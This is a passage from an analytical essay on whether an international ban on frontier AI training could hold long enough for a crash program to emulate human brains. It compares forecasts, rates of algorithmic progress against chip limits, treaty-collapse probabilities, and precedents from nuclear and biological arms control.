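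Skipping the monkey stage would save 3 to 9 years. Mouse experiments can show whether the learning rules work, but not whether an emulation can plan far ahead or behave normally in a complex social group. Schons expects human emulation to require either primate studies or experiments on simpler human tissue grown in a dish. Governments in a hurry might choose the tissue, but it has no behavior to compare with a person's.

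### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Europe has spent heavily on simulating mammal brains, with disappointing results. Blue Brain, a Swiss project led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. In 2009 Markram said a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

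According to Schons, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected. One of its published models had 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of the number in a rat's brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the Human Brain Project's plans and management. The project later turned mainly to building research tools.

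Blue Brain tried to simulate a brain before anyone had measured one in enough detail. Researchers had no wiring map of a whole rodent brain, so they had to estimate most connections from general rules. A crash program would avoid that mistake if it mapped each animal's brain before simulating it and moved to the next animal only after passing a test. It could still make a similar mistake if a government set a date for human emulation before anyone knew how many measurements the learning rules required.

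The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, is a more encouraging example of big science, but it resembles scanning more than modeling. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) thinks scanning is basically engineering and could take about a decade once serious work begins, as the genome did. Sandberg sees no good comparison for turning a scan into a running model, because researchers will learn what kind of problem it is only after much of the work is done.

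Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reviews predictions from 2014, when several large brain projects were beginning. Mineault concludes that clear aims and good governance matter, and that outsiders can often see early whether a project has them. This is a reason for a crash program to publish the test for each stage in advance and let outsiders judge the results.

A new project at Stanford University will record people's brain activity with powerful MRI scanners and magnetic sensors as they watch, listen and remember, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). The researchers plan to collect data for five years and train a predictive model on it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Each measurement will combine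 the activity of a great many neurons, and many different learning rules could produce the same combined signal, so even a successful model would be closer to a simulation than an emulation.

### When forecasters expect a human emulation

The published forecasts use different methods and do not all predict the same achievement.

| Forecast | Method | What counts as success | Date for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
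| Sandberg, 2014 | 100,000 computer-generated scenarios | A one-to-one model of a brain, running in real time | Median 2064; middle half 2053–2080 |
| Asimov Press, 2026 | Cost trends and expert interviews | A generic human brain with realistic behavior | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Article about the 2025 report on the field | A model that behaves like a brain for the same reasons | "A few decades" away |
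| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Survey of neuroscientists | A copy whose behavior nobody could tell from the original's | Median 2125; 10% chance by 2075, 90% by 2200 |

Sandberg's model assigns a random date to each of three requirements: enough computing power, a working scanner and enough neuroscience. Emulation arrives when the last of them does. Computing power was last in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With different data on computing costs, the median date for emulation moved to 2059, and neuroscience was last in about half of the scenarios where emulation arrived. The medians leave out scenarios in which it never arrives. Sandberg says the results mostly reflect his own guesses.

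A crash program would probably succeed sooner than Sandberg estimates. His model assumes that spending on computing is between $1 million and $1 billion, and that serious research could begin at any time over thirty years. A government could spend more and start at once. That would remove much of the delay caused by computing, but not the delay caused by neuroscience, where Sandberg's estimate is least certain.

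Schons assumes generous funding and no major setbacks, so the late 2040s is optimistic even for a well-funded project. The Allen Institute's estimate adds little independent support, because its article is about the report Schons led, and one of the report's co-authors works at the institute. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not be copies of a trusted researcher, with that person's knowledge and values. Copying a particular person would take further work, and Schons gives no date for it.

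The survey's estimates are more pessimistic, and its definition of emulation is stricter. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues contacted memory researchers and people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference, with response rates of 12 and 7 percent. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that an emulation would exist. The median 50 percent dates were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The human date is approximate because the answer options jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. The survey did not ask respondents to imagine a crash program, so their answers are a better guide to the field's normal pace than to what a government could achieve in an emergency.

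Some forecasts with much earlier dates rely on AI. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a person within five years. He hoped that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, could learn how a brain's structure produces its activity. He also thought a scan would take a year and cost under $100 million. Even Binder's lower estimate for a one-year scan is $1 billion to $2 billion, not counting chemicals, and it relies on microscopes that do not yet exist. Binder's 7 to 20 months would begin only after AGI arrived.

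Sandberg's model includes no separate speedup from AI, and the survey did not ask respondents to assume one. Schons expects AI to help greatly with some tasks but doubts that the gains will multiply, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve living or preserved tissue.

The relevant forecast therefore depends on the kind of pause. Under Plan A, researchers would have expert-level AI, and something like Binder's schedule might be possible. MIRI's draft treaty would stop AI development before that level but let people keep running existing models, which are already useful for writing software and analyzing data. Schons's forecast fits that situation best, though even its later dates do not allow for the extra work of copying a particular person.

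## How fast forbidden training would get cheaper

A crash program to emulate a human brain might take from 15 to more than 40 years. A halt would have to keep superintelligence out of reach for that whole time, even though AI keeps getting cheaper to train. Most of the saving comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less computation. gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for download in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from OpenAI's models that the computation needed for a given score on that test fell by a factor of two to five each year.

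In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, inspectors would have to cut the size limit for unmonitored clusters to a third every year to keep the same assurance. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would fall below a single chip in about two and a half years, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

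Progress can also come in jumps. The 2024 study estimates that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors could anticipate a steady trend and tighten the rules, but they might get little warning of another jump like that.

### Sixteen chips and one very large training run

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the draft's ban on some AI research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Suppose someone wanted to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. At 8-bit precision an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. If sixteen of them ran at half that rate:

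16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 3.1 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 1,000 years

Each year of threefold progress divides that time by three. If a research ban slowed progress tenfold, the same division would take ten years.

| Years into the halt | Time needed, threefold progress | Time needed, progress slowed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
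| 6.3 | 1 year | 500 years |
| 10 | 6 days | 330 years |
| 20 | 9 seconds | 110 years |
| 30 | – | 37 years |

The trend can't continue indefinitely, because nobody will train a frontier model on sixteen chips in nine seconds. But another six or seven years of it would be enough to make the chip limit ineffective.

A reader of MIRI's draft did the first step of this calculation at 16-bit precision, got nearly 2,000 years, and argued that the limit was too strict. The reader proposed a limit of 64 chips, which would still need about 50 years even if methods became ten times more efficient. But if efficiency triples each year, a tenfold improvement takes only about two years.

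The calculation leaves out memory. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes. Storing a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes 1,000 gigabytes, and training usually needs several times more memory than the finished model. Better methods would therefore have to shrink the model as well as reduce the computation needed to train it. They have often done both. For example, gpt-oss-20b has about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-3.

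A small project would also struggle to get good data. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it, though a project working under a halt would have much less money to work around them.

Cheaper hardware matters less here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Because the draft limits computing capacity and not spending, cheaper hardware would not increase the size of the largest cluster that can go unmonitored, but more people could afford one that size.

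Building superintelligence may also take more computation than matching a model from 2025, though nobody knows how much more. Even a large difference may not add much delay. If superintelligence took a thousand times as much computation as the run in the example, threefold progress each year would make up the difference in a little over six years.

### Estimates from 1.3-fold to 16-fold a year

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress either by tracking the least computation that any model has used to reach a chosen level of capability, or by fitting a statistical model to computation, release dates and test scores. Both methods are short of data because companies often keep their training computation secret. The *International AI Safety Report* puts algorithmic progress at two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure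 is between twofold and fiftyfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median estimate that the computation needed to match an existing AI capability falls 16-fold each year. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the computation. The catch-up rate is higher than the rate of progress at the frontier, and it arguably applies to a hidden project that only wants to match existing AI. To go further, the project would need another source of progress, because a halt would leave it without better models to learn from.

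Other recent estimates are much lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that the computation needed for a given score fell only 1.57-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate 2.1-fold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks that improvements to the core learning methods since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year.

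The next table repeats the sixteen-chip calculation for each rate. The estimates do not all measure the same thing, so the table shows only roughly how much the choice of rate matters.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until sixteen H100s could finish the run in one year | With progress slowed tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core methods only | 1.3-fold | 26 | 260 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 15 | 150 |
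| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 9 | 93 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 6 | 63 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3 | 30 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16-fold | 2.5 | 25 |

In every row of the table, a chip limit alone would fail before a 40-year halt ended. For the limit to last 40 years, research would have to slow by a factor of about six if the threefold figure is right, or about thirteen if Epoch AI's figure is right. There is no good evidence on how much a ban would slow research.

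Some agreement between the middle estimates may be accidental. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) supports the training figure by noting that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has also fallen about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks prices fell mainly because companies distilled large models into small ones, which would make the match a coincidence.

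As a check, Byrnes cites nanochat, a program that now matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $73 in training costs instead of about $43,000. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes's rough guess is that 6-fold came from hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. Without the hardware gains, the cost would still have fallen 100-fold, roughly halving each year.

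### Gains that need large computers

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which finds efficiency gains of roughly four- to eightfold a year, makes this assumption because its data are too limited to test it.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its improved parts with older versions, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same score. These improvements, together with others for which they used published estimates, reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 100. The 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

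They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a better one. Extending the trend to the size of a typical notable model in 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage. A change in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more data also helped more at large scale. This change and the switch to transformers account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

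Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from building larger computers for a design researchers already had. Byrnes points out that if developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the usual method would still have recorded progress every year. A halt would end this kind of progress without banning any research, because training runs would stop growing.

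Chip limits could also make new methods harder to find. A method that helps only at large scale looks unpromising in a small test, so researchers without large computers might drop it. If most gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on computing, including legal ones, to slow algorithmic progress substantially.

This is encouraging for a halt, but sixteen H100s are a large computer by the standards of these experiments. In a year they could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly forty times the 2023 scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found the large gains. An unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore already make good use of the transformer, and would miss only the improvements that need even larger runs.

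The evidence for scale-dependence is also thin. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that AI improved over a recent year in which training computation hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependence.

Data improvements may be harder for a halt to slow. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data cut the compute needed for training 12-fold over six years and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold, though all the runs used 10^19 FLOP or less. They warn that large models may gain less from careful filtering, and that people can only filter the same web pages so many times. But they also report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error. MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing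 AI models, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody used those models to look for them.

### A method that might need far less

Byrnes thinks progress in language models has been slower than most estimates, but he does not expect chip limits to protect anyone for long. He expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, one that would not get its abilities from a huge store of training data and could reach AGI with very little computation. Researchers could develop it by experimenting with toy models and publishing what they found. Byrnes thinks that once they succeeded, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

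The human brain is some evidence that such a method could exist, since a person learns to reason from far less text than a language model needs. When a reader raised brain-like designs with the AI Futures Project, an *AI 2040* author replied that people have looked for such a method for a long time, which suggests the problem is hard, and that sudden large improvements at low levels of computation have been rare. The author added that advances in neuroscience might make the problem easier.

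That last point brings back Salamon's worry about brain-like AI, because a crash program to emulate people might discover what Byrnes's new method requires. If Byrnes is right, a halt would depend almost entirely on its rules about research.

### Making fewer chips

Governments could also reduce the number of chips in the world. For a hidden training run, however, this gives less protection than slowing research, because the time until a cluster can finish the run in one year grows only with the logarithm of the task:

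years of protection = log(years the run would take now) ÷ log(yearly gain)

For the sixteen-chip example, log(1,000) ÷ log(3) gives the 6.3 years in the first table. Lowering the limit to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues say might become necessary, would add less than eight months. Even a tenfold cut in the limit would add only about two years. Halving the pace of research would double the period to nearly 13 years.

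A smaller total supply of chips would also help if a country openly left the agreement and used its chips to race for superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues worry about. Their draft would let the United States and China cap yearly production of AI chips at a level that would replace old chips and allow modest growth without building up a stockpile. A stricter treaty could ban new AI chips, and the world's supply would then shrink as old chips wore out, even if governments destroyed none.

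Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them, as one reader of *AI 2040* wanted. They decided against it because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and believe strong monitoring would be enough.

In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily and accept that some algorithmic progress would continue, more slowly. The participant guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would be long enough for a crash program that went well, but not for one that took 40 years. The guess is more plausible if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because scarce chips would then slow research as well as training. If Byrnes is right, scarce chips would not help much. Restricting the supply would also leave fewer chips for running emulations.

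### What a pause could not take back

Governments can block new papers and models, but they cannot recall the ones people already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using these models. The draft would ban further training of them only above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about ten weeks, so the chip limit would not physically prevent it, although the models might be too large for the chips' memory.

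This weakens the sixteen-chip calculation, which assumes that a hidden project would train its model from scratch. A project that started with a downloaded model would already have most of the benefit of a very large training run.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best models that companies keep on their own servers by an average of four months. The true gap may be wider, because *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, which developers cannot train their models to pass. Either way, a halt that began now would leave people all over the world with AI less than a year behind the best models available to the public.

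A halt could still keep companies' private methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. A developer whose efficiency tripled each year would take nearly four years to close that gap. The openness that Plan A requires could give the least efficient developers much of that progress at once.

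## How long an international ban could last

A treaty that makes dangerous training technically infeasible can still fail because a government decides to leave. Human brain emulation would take 15 to more than 40 years on the rough schedule for a crash program. Member countries would have to keep to the agreement through many changes of leader and probably at least one serious crisis between the United States and China. Nobody can forecast politics that far ahead, but a simple model shows what different guesses imply.

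### A constant chance of collapse

Suppose a ban has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year. Then:

chance of lasting *T* years = (1 − *p*)^*T*

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| 6.7% (even odds of failing within ten years) | 25% | 12.5% | 3% |

In the last row, the ban has a 50% chance of surviving each decade, so it has a 12.5% chance of lasting 30 years.

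These rates are hard to tell apart while a ban is young. A ban with a 5 percent yearly risk of ending has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, so surviving that long would be only weak evidence of a lower risk. Surviving longer would be stronger evidence. Suppose people initially thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. They should give the ban a 39 percent chance of lasting 30 years. If it lasted the first ten, the 1 percent risk would look much more likely, and they should then give it a 62 percent chance of lasting the remaining 20.

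The real risk of the ban ending would vary over time. It might jump with each US presidential election, and there are seven or eight of those in 30 years. If each election had a 10 percent chance of leading to US withdrawal, the ban would have a 48 percent chance of lasting through seven, not counting the risk from political events in China. The risk might fall as inspectors gained experience, or rise as training got cheaper.

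### When a faster program helps most

Binder's memo uses the same model to ask when speeding up emulation is most valuable. If the yearly risk is small, the ban's expected life *L* is about 1/*p* years, and the chance that it outlasts a program of *T* years is roughly e^(−*T*/*L*). Finishing Δ years sooner raises that chance by about:

(Δ/*L*) × e^(−*T*/*L*)

This is close to zero when *L* is very short or very long, for the same reasons that an early start makes little difference then. The maximum is where the derivative with respect to *L* is zero:

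e^(−*T*/*L*) × (*T*/*L*³ − 1/*L*²) = 0, so *L* = *T*

A faster program helps most when the ban's expected life equals the emulation's build time. The gain is Δ/(e*T*), where Δ is the time saved and *T* is the build time, or about 37 percent of the fraction of build time saved. Saving 0.3 months out of 12 gives a gain of 0.9 percent. Binder used 0.3 percent instead, because the ban's expected life is unlikely to match the build time so closely.

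The gains are larger over decades than over months. The next table shows what happens if a program takes 25 years instead of 30.

| Expected life of the ban | Chance it lasts 30 years | Chance it lasts 25 years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| 15 years | 14% | 19% | 5 points |
| 30 years | 37% | 43% | 7 points |
| 50 years | 55% | 61% | 6 points |
| 100 years | 74% | 78% | 4 points |

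The gain from shortening the work on emulation does not depend very sharply on how long the ban is expected to last. For any expected life between 15 and 50 years, cutting five years from the work raises the chance of having an emulation before the ban collapses by at least five percentage points. The emulated researchers would still need time after that to solve alignment.

Because the chance depends only on the ratio of *T* to *L*, cutting a 30-year program to 25 years has the same effect as raising the ban's expected life from 30 years to 36. A government that can afford only one of these should therefore compare the cost of speeding up the program, such as by buying more microscopes, with the cost of prolonging the ban, such as by hiring more inspectors.

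### What happened to earlier bans

| Ban | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | In force since 1963 | No party has left; France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Open for signature since 1996 | Never took effect; North Korea tested six times from 2006 to 2017; Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force since 1970 | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; nine countries now have nuclear weapons |
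| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975 | Still in force; the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I and New START | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | The first expired on schedule; Russia suspended the second in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
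| Human reproductive cloning | National bans since the 1990s, UN declaration in 2005 | No confirmed birth |

The four treaties between Washington and Moscow were in force for a combined 91 years, and all have ended. They failed at a rate of 4.4 percent a year, or 3.3 percent if START I's planned expiry does not count as a failure. At those rates, a ban would have a 26 to 37 percent chance of lasting 30 years. Four treaties are a small sample, and bad relations between the same two governments damaged more than one of them.

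The Partial Test Ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have been in force for a combined 170 years without a collapse. If each had faced a 2 percent risk of collapse every year, the chance of all three lasting this long would be about 3 percent, so their true risk was probably lower. But people remember these treaties partly because they lasted. The record would look worse if it included the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which the great powers renounced war, because it failed to prevent the Second World War.

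An AI halt looks more like the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, because it would stop the two strongest rivals from building something both of them want. The longer-lasting treaties asked less of the great powers. The 1963 test ban still let them test bombs underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. But the comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A government could expect to become stronger by secretly building more missiles, but it would have no reason to secretly build a superintelligence if it believed that doing so would kill everyone, including its own leaders.

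The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban can stay in force while a member secretly breaks it. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors while it was setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the program only in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. The treaty had no inspectors, and other governments could suspect the truth but not prove it. If one country broke an AI halt on that scale for that long, it might not matter that the treaty was still in force.

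A large AI data center is much harder to disguise than a biological weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine plant, so an AI halt's limits on data centers would be easier to verify than a bioweapons ban. Its ban on research would be no easier to verify, since a few people working on better algorithms would be at least as hard to find as a few people working on anthrax.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does have inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council. The discovery of Iran's secret program in 2002 led to sanctions and then to the 2015 nuclear deal. The treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and the world has so far lived with the exceptions. An AI halt might have to meet a stricter standard, because even one exception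 could be fatal if it led to superintelligence.

Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent for a lasting ban. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nearly thirty years later nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists, although no worldwide treaty forbids human cloning. But a cloned person would have no military use and hardly any commercial value, and attempts to clone one would probably cause many miscarriages and produce sick children. Scientists saw more to gain from editing the genes of human embryos, and a similar taboo against that was broken sooner. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, six years after researchers showed how to use the editing tool CRISPR, and went to prison for it.

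### Cheating and leaving

Scher and colleagues think verification and enforcement could sustain a halt, potentially for decades. Frontier AI is easier to police than most technologies because it needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would check each other through inspections and their own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the other or a neutral agency. A small executive council could change the rules quickly as the technology changed.

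The ban would have to include other countries early. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but neither country enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two countries together could persuade nearly every other country to join, and could suppress any remaining projects.

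The claim that secret projects would be weak has some support. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply apparently from one of the scenario's authors estimates that an illegal project under Plan A would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance that spies would discover a hidden project at over 70 percent, assuming a shutdown with the chip industry dismantled. That might deter a government that expected to be bombed if caught, but it leaves a sizable chance that spies would miss the project.

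Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, expect China to cheat. They argue that Beijing likes AI arms control because the rule of law will keep the United States compliant while China uses the agreement to get ahead. The Soviet weapons program is a good precedent for this worry, but it faced no inspections. Dodge and Hochberg also leave out that the United States usually ends agreements by withdrawing openly and legally, as it did with missile treaties in 2002 and 2019 and the Iran deal in 2018. Chinese negotiators could reasonably worry that the United States would withdraw from an AI agreement too.

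Inspections do much less to stop a country from leaving than to stop it from cheating. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main nuclear limits. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the deal had barely lasted two years. Russia suspended New START in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, after years of successful inspections, and the treaty's fixed term ended three years later. Sanctions and threats of force might keep a small country in the ban, but if the United States or China left, only the other would be strong enough to respond, and the response could mean war.

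People disagree about whether the two governments would want to leave. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant argued that fear of AI would not hold the deal together. If both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when it puts them at a disadvantage. The first argument is stronger against Plan A, where the two sides would keep raising the limit and a little extra capability would be useful. If the halt were set well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, a country would gain less by slightly exceeding the limit, although doing so might also seem safer.

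Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that a common danger would settle the argument over relative power. The two governments would still have to decide who keeps the technological lead and who may inspect buildings linked to the military. Washington would find it hard to accept terms that gave China time to catch up, and Beijing would see terms that preserved an American lead as containment. Friedman is writing about Plan A, but Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would also give up the US lead. Even if the two governments settled these questions, they might have to do so again whenever the balance of power between them changed.

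A ban could also weaken without any country withdrawing. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry imagined this under Plan A. An Indian company publishes a paper on making its AI easier to use, and academics start to suspect that the AI has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and dozens of other complaints to deal with. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The reader thought rules on algorithms could slow progress by no more than half, and trusted governments much more to control factories and chips. A complete research ban would leave fewer unclear cases than Plan A, but MIRI's draft would still allow narrow AI, so inspectors would face some of the same disputes.

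The AI Futures Project says a shutdown deal will probably break down eventually. *AI 2040 Plan S Shut It All Down*, a podcast episode, reports that the project's authors think the deal would "plausibly collapse within a decade". The episode appears to be AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of what they think. If "plausibly" means even odds, the estimate matches the last row of the first table.

The project also has some experience with wargames, in which people play the governments and companies. Its *AI 2040* page lists tabletop exercises among the sources for Plan A. In the discussion of MIRI's draft, an advocate of Plan A said that "a number of wargames" had tested this kind of regime and that it often broke down. The advocate did not say how many games there were or how the deals failed, although another participant asked. The advocate also thought governments could make such a deal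 harder to leave.

Wargames are better at revealing how a plan could fail than at measuring how often it would, because players know the game will end in a few hours, want something to happen, and will not die if it goes wrong. Most of the rival plans also lack a detailed public scenario, and Larsen (2026) notes in a follow-up post about further research that nobody has publicly gamed out the alternatives in nearly as much depth as *Plan A*. A useful test of the halt would be to run many games from the same starting point, changing one rule at a time, and publish the results.

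Some people would put more effort into making a pause last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, says people could spend a pause meant to last decades working on alignment or human enhancement, or they could "fortify" the pause so that it can continue indefinitely. Doing both seems sensible under the model, because a longer-lasting ban and a shorter emulation program raise the same probability.

### After a collapse

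In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear bombs, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest bomb ever exploded. There were 178 nuclear tests worldwide in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958, and no year since has had as many. Weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium, so they had many designs to test. But the Partial Test Ban followed in 1963, so the collapse of one ban does not rule out a better one later.

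An AI race could restart faster than it stopped for the same reason. How much faster would depend on what had accumulated in the meantime. Suppose a ban collapsed after 15 years, the number of chips had grown by 5 percent a year, and the research ban had slowed threefold yearly progress in algorithms by a factor of ten. The combined gain in chips and methods would be:

1.05^15 × 3^1.5 ≈ 2.1 × 5.2 ≈ 11

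If the number of chips had instead grown by 30 percent a year and research had slowed only by half:

1.3^15 × 3^7.5 ≈ 51 × 3,800 ≈ 190,000

In the first case, developers would restart with about 11 times as much effective computing power as they had when they stopped. In the second, they could try to jump several generations at once, with no experience of the models in between.

Supporters of a halt can reply that nobody has to move that fast. In the discussion of MIRI's draft, one pointed out that governments able to choose a slow, careful restart could still choose it 30 years later. That is true if they end the halt by agreement. If the halt collapsed, they would no longer control the pace, and the collapse might have come from a war or the discovery of a secret project, when each side had most reason to fear the other.

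A long ban might also erase the leads that a fallback plan depends on. In what Alexander calls Plan C, cautious companies a few months ahead of their rivals stop just short of superintelligence and spend those months on alignment. After years at a standstill, the companies and countries that were behind could have caught up, leaving nobody with months to spend on alignment.

Dismantling the chip industry would prevent much of this, because developers would have to wait for new factories. The reader who proposed dismantling it also hoped that the world would improve in the meantime, and suggested that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. However, France and Germany fought each other in the Second World War before they became friends.

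A collapse would also make Salamon's worry about brain-like AI more serious. If the ban collapsed in year 25 of a 30-year emulation program, AI companies could use 25 years of research on how neurons learn, but there would be no emulated researchers to help with alignment.

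## Whether limits on AI chips would stop emulations from running

Having fewer AI chips makes a ban harder to cheat on, but emulations would need those chips too. The most detailed public estimate is that one emulated person would occupy about 20,000 H100s, enough to train a frontier AI model. MIRI's draft treaty would allow such a cluster under inspection, but a treaty that dismantled the chip industry would not, unless governments set some hardware aside.

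### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two models of the human brain. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Binder's memo starts from the detailed model, which advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second. Each synapse needs about 8 operations per step:

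170 trillion synapses × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The 86 billion neurons add only about 2 percent.

H100s are poorly suited to this work. Their fastest circuits multiply dense tables of numbers, whereas a brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. An H100's ordinary circuits perform 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second at 32-bit precision, so the arithmetic would take about 209,000 chips. But fetching 16 bytes of data for every synapse at every step would take nine million chips, or about a million if they could often reuse data they had just fetched.

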